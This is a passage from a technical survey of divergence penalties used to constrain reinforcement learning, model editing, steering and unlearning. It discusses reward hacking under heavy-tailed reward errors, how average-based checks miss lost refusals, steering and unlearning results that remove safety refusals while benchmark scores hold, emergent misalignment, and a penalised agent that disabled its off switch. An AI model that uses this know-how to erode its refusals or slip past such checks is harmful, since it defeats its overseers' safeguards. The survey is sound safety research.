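| Best action, 5% random | KL | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In 9 of the 16 settings, no run had a workable strength λ. In the other 7, some runs did, but the right λ could differ from one run to another.

This test is stricter than that of Laidlaw and colleagues, who examined whether a penalised agent could improve on the reference policy. A penalty can pass their test without giving the best policy the highest score. Opryshko and colleagues also compared only three ready-made policies and did not train any agent with the penalty. An agent trained that way might find a fourth policy that is better than the frozen one and does not hack. The two studies' tomato-world results are still hard to reconcile, although the studies used different reference policies and involved different ways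 to hack.

Their own method does not use a distance from a reference policy. Before learning from a new experience, the agent forecasts how it would behave with and without that experience, and rejects the experience if learning from it would lead to lower reward by the agent's current estimate. The resulting agents performed about as well as the oracle, but they needed initial data free of hacking.

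### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL limit has a further weakness if errors in the reward can be extremely large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy has an average reward above the target and a KL divergence from the reference policy below the limit.

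Suppose the reference policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, so it exceeds a million once in 10¹⁸ responses. A new policy that reaches such rewards once in 100,000 responses, and otherwise behaves like the reference, has an average reward at least 10 higher. Its KL divergence from the reference is 0.0003 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is 100 million. A policy that reaches even higher rewards, less often, can achieve the same gain with a smaller KL divergence.

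If true usefulness has no heavy tail, a small KL divergence from the reference policy leaves it almost unchanged. But if the error in the measured reward is heavy-tailed, that reward can still rise without limit while the policy becomes no more useful than the reference. Kwa and colleagues point out that replacing action probabilities with occupancy measures does not help if the divergence is still KL. When the error and true usefulness are independent and both light-tailed, however, the best policy becomes more and more useful as the KL penalty weakens.

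The theorem proves that bad policies exist within the limit, but training may not find them. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined also seemed to be light-tailed. The researchers searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards and calculated that a policy using the best sequence 1 per cent of the time would be 13.35 nats from the reference and gain only about 0.02 in reward. They warn that future reward models may have heavier tails.

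*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with a Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order. A higher order gives more weight to outcomes that the new policy has made much more common. As the order approaches 1, the measure becomes KL, and at order 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²). The paper proves that limiting a Rényi divergence of order above 1 also limits the average reward for a class of heavy-tailed rewards. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on a reward model, higher orders reduced extreme rewards and kept the proxy reward closer to a more trusted reward than KL did.

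The class includes tails that fall like exp(−t^θ) for any positive θ, but not the 1/t³ tail above. That example has a finite variance, so the chi-squared limit, σ·√χ², still applies to it. Both results restrict how far the measured reward can rise, but a policy can stay within either limit while its true usefulness falls.

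## Which inputs are measured, and what happens to safety behaviour on the rest

A limit on divergence restricts a model only on the inputs that go into the measurement. A distance between two models' outputs or activations usually has the form

D = Σ q(x)·d(x),

where d(x) is the difference between the models on input x and q(x) is the weight given to x. If q(x) is zero, the changed model can do anything on x without adding to D. Refusals of harmful requests are rare in ordinary text, so their weight is usually zero or close to it.

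### A change on one input in 10,000

Suppose 1 in 10,000 inputs is a harmful request. The original model refuses these requests with probability 0.99 and the changed model with probability 0.01, and the two models agree on everything else. With the original model as the first argument, the KL divergence on a harmful request is 0.98·ln 99, or 4.50 nats. The average over all inputs is 0.00045 nats. Changing a 50/50 choice to 51.5/48.5 on every input would give the same average.

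The changed model's behaviour on the harmful requests can raise the average only slightly. If the model gives every possible answer a probability of at least one in a million, the divergence on a single input is at most ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, and the average is at most 0.0014 nats.

In practice, researchers estimate the average from a sample. A random sample of 1,000 inputs has a 90 per cent chance of containing no harmful requests, in which case the measured divergence is zero. The sample would need about 30,000 inputs to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

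### What the methods average over

AlphaEdit protects its sample of keys from Wikipedia, and keys outside the sample have no direct protection.

FisherEdit could measure the importance of weights on any reference set, but Yang and colleagues used only MMLU exam questions. A weight that matters only for refusals would have a small gradient on all these questions, so FisherEdit would assign it low importance and do little to limit changes to it.

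FishBack recalculates its metric for each prompt, so it could in principle preserve a refusal if someone steered the model on a harmful request. Wang and colleagues tested it only on web text, with 50 contexts per layer for GPT-2 Small and Llama-3-8B and 100 for Qwen3-8B. They used only contexts where the three most likely next tokens were verb forms, which excludes the start of a typical refusal, where the likely tokens are words such as "I" and "sorry".

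In unlearning, the retain set in TOFU consists of questions about the invented authors that the model is not meant to forget. RWKU checks for damage with facts related to the unlearning target and with MMLU questions.

None of these collections was built to include requests that a model should refuse, although a large sample of web pages may contain a few by accident. Tests of agents have had a similar gap. One penalty passed every test with sushi, vases and boxes but still led agents to disable their off switch.

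### Average and worst-case measures

A worst-case measure takes the largest d(x) instead of the average. Other measures fall in between, such as the average over the worst 1 per cent of inputs, or an average that gives harmful requests half the total weight. For the example above, they give very different values:

| Measure | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|
| Average over all inputs | 0.00045 |
| Average over the worst 1% of inputs | 0.045 |
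| Half the weight on harmful requests | 2.25 |
| Worst single input | 4.50 |

The average is the easiest to estimate, because a few thousand inputs give a reasonable figure unless rare inputs account for most of it. Nobody can check every prompt to find the true maximum, and a search finds only the worst prompt it tries, so its result may be far too low.

A worst-case measure also penalises the change an edit is meant to make. If an edit lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.99 to 0.01 when someone asks where the Space Needle is, the divergence on that prompt is again 4.50 nats. A correct edit and a complete loss of refusals therefore receive the same score. To avoid this, a designer has to exclude from the measure every prompt whose answer should change, including rephrasings and questions about the consequences of the new fact.

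Giving harmful requests more weight is more practical, but it requires a list of such requests and protects refusals of other kinds of requests only if the model handles them similarly. The spectral norm requires no list, but it restricts harmless changes as much as harmful ones.

### Steering and refusal

Experiments on activation steering give the clearest evidence that a model can refuse fewer harmful requests while its scores on standard tests barely change. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) used 100 harmful requests, all of which the models refused without steering. Steering the models in random directions raised the rate of harmful compliance from zero to between 1 and 13 per cent, depending on the model and the request. Another language model judged the answers and counted incoherent text as safe, so these rates do not simply reflect broken output.

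The researchers also chose strengths at which the models kept their general abilities. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering at these strengths lowered MMLU accuracy by less than 1 per cent, but 4.6 per cent of the combinations of request and direction produced a harmful answer, compared with 3.8 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B. The rate on Llama ranged from 0.1 per cent for requests about sexual content to 13 per cent for requests about fraud, so even an average over harmful requests can obscure which topics are worst affected.

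These changes were large in Euclidean distance because the steering vectors were long compared with typical activations. A limit on lost exam accuracy would have allowed them, but a strict limit on activation distance would have ruled them out, probably along with much useful steering.

Directions with a known meaning were no safer. Korznikov and colleagues took some from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into interpretable features. The rate on Llama was again 4.6 per cent. A feature for Portuguese made the model answer in Portuguese, as intended, but also turned a refusal into a harmful answer. The harmful features were almost perpendicular to a known refusal direction, so checking for overlap with that direction would not have identified them.

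*Steering Externalities* (2026) reports similar damage from vectors with practical uses, such as making a model more compliant or making it answer in the JSON data format. The formatting result is more surprising, because formatting has no obvious connection with refusal. The vectors weakened refusals in Llama and Gemma models even though the researchers derived them from harmless data. The paper traces this to two effects. Steering lowered the probability of the words that open a refusal, and it made the activations for harmful requests more like those for harmless ones.

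*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) covers six models with 3 to 32 billion weights. In the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, steering towards self-awareness raised the share of attempts that obtained harmful answers from 4 to 42 per cent.

### Editing and unlearning

The evidence on model editing is older and less direct. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) measured the safety of edited versions of Llama-2-7B with TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and ToxiGen, which tests whether it recognises toxic statements. With most editing methods, a few dozen edits were enough to lower the scores.

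With many methods, the scores then rose at 100 edits. The paper suggests they rose because the edits had badly disrupted the model's knowledge, so a higher score did not mean a safer model. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or a related method, models produced only empty strings or random characters. Such a model would score as perfectly safe on a test that only counts harmful answers.

TruthfulQA and ToxiGen also don't test refusal. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026), a thesis, counts harmful answers directly and compares the edited models that gave the most and the fewest:

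| Llama-2-7B | MMLU | HellaSwag (common sense) | TruthfulQA, one correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.15% | 78.6% | 29.87% |
| Edited, most harmful answers | 44.73% | 77.9% | 29.15% |
| Edited, fewest harmful answers | 44.88% | 78.2% | 27.34% |

MMLU and HellaSwag barely distinguish the two edited models, and TruthfulQA gives the higher score to the one with more harmful answers.

Unlearning can target refusals themselves. A medical chatbot, for example, may need to answer questions that a general assistant should decline. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, used NPO to make two models stop refusing requests on one topic. To limit side effects, they accepted a version of the model only if its accuracy on five MMLU subjects fell by less than 3 per cent. The table shows how often the models refused after the researchers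 targeted "safety", a category of harmful requests from public safety benchmarks. "Added refusals" means the researchers also trained the model on refusals from the other topics and on harmless examples.

| Refusals, % | Mistral-7B: original | Unlearned | Added refusals | Qwen-7B: original | Unlearned | Added refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (target) | 94.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 | 98.0 | 18.3 | 16.1 |
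| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 | 93.0 | 13.0 | 55.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 | 100 | 62.0 | 70.0 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 96.5 | 94.0 | 100 | 71.0 | 83.0 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| *MMLU accuracy* | 59.1 | 58.0 | 58.2 | 71.7 | 71.5 | 70.2 |

Qwen's exam accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, while its refusal rate on cybersecurity fell by 80 points. How far refusals fell depended on the topic. When the researchers targeted cybersecurity instead, Mistral's refusal rate fell from 94 to 64 per cent on safety, but only from 96.5 to 94.5 per cent on bias.

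Mushtaq and colleagues also tracked the KL divergence between the original and unlearned Qwen models at the first token of the answer. It rose on the other topics as training continued, so measuring KL on the affected requests did reveal the side effect.

The added refusals brought Mistral's refusal rate on cybersecurity back to slightly above its original level, but recovered less than a third of the loss on bias. Their effect also depended on the training objective. They worked better when the researchers fine-tuned the model on compliant answers instead of using unlearning, and in that case raised Mistral's refusal rate on bias from 45 to 96 per cent.

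Overlap between topics may explain where the damage spread. In Mistral's fifth layer, the safety direction overlapped with the activations for all the other topics, while the cybersecurity direction overlapped mainly with the safety activations. This matches the pattern of lost refusals, but two targeted topics are too few to establish a rule.

### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can cause bad behaviour well beyond failures to refuse. In 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models then gave harmful answers to everyday questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

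A very simple weight change can cause emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* produced it with a single rank-one adapter, which adds a matrix of the same form as a ROME edit, and found it in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights. Changing the pace of training does not seem to easily prevent it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tried 29 learning schedules on one model and one kind of data, and none improved broad alignment while fitting the training data equally well.

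*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but disputes its robustness, because the results were highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. At first, a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but much of this effect came from differences in answer length. After the researchers matched the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Any remedy that relies on added examples may likewise work partly through their length or format.

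### Comparing the defences

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares defences based on output probabilities, activations and weights with one that only adds data. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B separately on four sets of subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security, using 5,400 examples from each.

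The KL penalty measures the divergence from the original model on the fine-tuning examples and adds 0.1 times that value to the training loss. LDIFS penalises the squared Euclidean distance between the original and fine-tuned models' activations at every fifth layer. After training, SafeLoRA compares each weight change with the difference between the aligned model and its unaligned base version, and projects the change onto that difference if the two are too dissimilar. The last defence, interleaving, uses no distance measure. It mixes in harmless requests with good answers, equal to 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data.

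The researchers tested the models on 24 general questions and on new questions from the narrow domain. An ideal defence would remove harmful answers to the general questions but leave those in the narrow domain, which show that the model can still learn its task. The table shows averages over the four sets. The last column shows the average over three versions of a separate, harmless task in which arithmetic signs change meaning. For example, "+" means "multiply", so 4 + 2 equals 8.

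| Defence | Harmful answers, general | Harmful answers, narrow domain | Incoherent answers, general | Altered arithmetic solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% | 34.0% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Activation distance (LDIFS) | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% | 34.0% |
| Weight projection (SafeLoRA) | 10.8% | 20.5% | 3.3% | 31.8% |
| Added harmless data | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% | 34.4% |

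The KL penalty did more than make the model learn less. SafeLoRA reduced harmful answers in the narrow domain nearly as much as the penalty did, but left seven times as many harmful answers to general questions. On the code data, a KL penalty one tenth as strong cut general misalignment from 4.0 to 1.1 per cent without reducing what the model learned about insecure code.

LDIFS had almost no effect, even on what the model learned in the narrow domain. At the strengths tested, it evidently hardly restrained training, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether another measure of activation distance would work.

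The success of the KL penalty is surprising, because its average includes none of the general questions on which it prevented harm. The penalty leaves the model's answers to those questions free to change, but they change only if something in the training changes them. A likely explanation is that a broad shift in the model's behaviour also increases the divergence on the fine-tuning examples, so the penalty favours narrower ways of fitting them. Liu and colleagues found a similar effect in model editing with BetaEdit, where penalising changes to the keys of earlier edits also preserved general abilities, even though those keys do not represent general abilities. They prove that the penalty reduces the total change in the weights, provided that successive edits don't pull in opposite directions.

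Computing the penalty on the fine-tuning examples can keep the model from learning a new task. In the altered arithmetic, the right answers differ from the original model's, so the penalty discourages them along with every other change, and the model learned almost nothing. This does not happen with every new task. On questions in Faroese, the penalised model scored 44.6 per cent, compared with 41.6 per cent without a penalty.

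A later version of the study also tested reinforcement learning on school mathematics with a smaller Qwen model. Training alone raised accuracy from 66.3 to 90.7 per cent. Training with a KL penalty of strength 0.1 raised it only to 87.7 per cent, and a penalty of strength 1 lowered it to 61.3 per cent. With 5 per cent harmless data added, accuracy reached 91.3 per cent.

Added data therefore interfered much less with learning. Its main drawback was incoherence, which rose from 19.4 to 26.1 per cent on general questions after training on the security data. The later version reduces this problem with "on-policy" interleaving, which normally means that the model itself generates the added answers. On Qwen2.5-32B, averaged over the four sets, this lowered general misalignment from 30.3 to 5.1 per cent and incoherence from 7.7 to 1.8 per cent. Harmful answers in the narrow domain fell only from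 44.4 to 42.9 per cent.

This version also blurs the line between adding data and choosing a distance measure. If the added answers come from the original model, the average training loss on them is

−Σ P·ln Q = KL(P‖Q) + a constant,

where P is the original model's distribution and Q is the new model's. Training on these answers therefore minimises KL divergence from the original on the added prompts. The important difference from the KL penalty is in the inputs. A penalty on the fine-tuning examples opposes the new task directly, while one on unrelated prompts leaves the model free to learn it.

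The same applies to steering. Training a steered model to match the original on harmless prompts would help keep it useful, but the measure would give no weight to refusals. Protecting refusals directly requires prompts that include harmful requests, which Mushtaq and colleagues used when they added refusals to their training data.

Even a model that stays close to the original on all these inputs may not stay safe after further training. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo, Nanda and others in which a KL penalty kept misalignment narrow, but a little more training without the penalty made it broad. The survey *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) describes a proof that a model can pass every test in a fixed set and still become severely misaligned after a single harmless training update.
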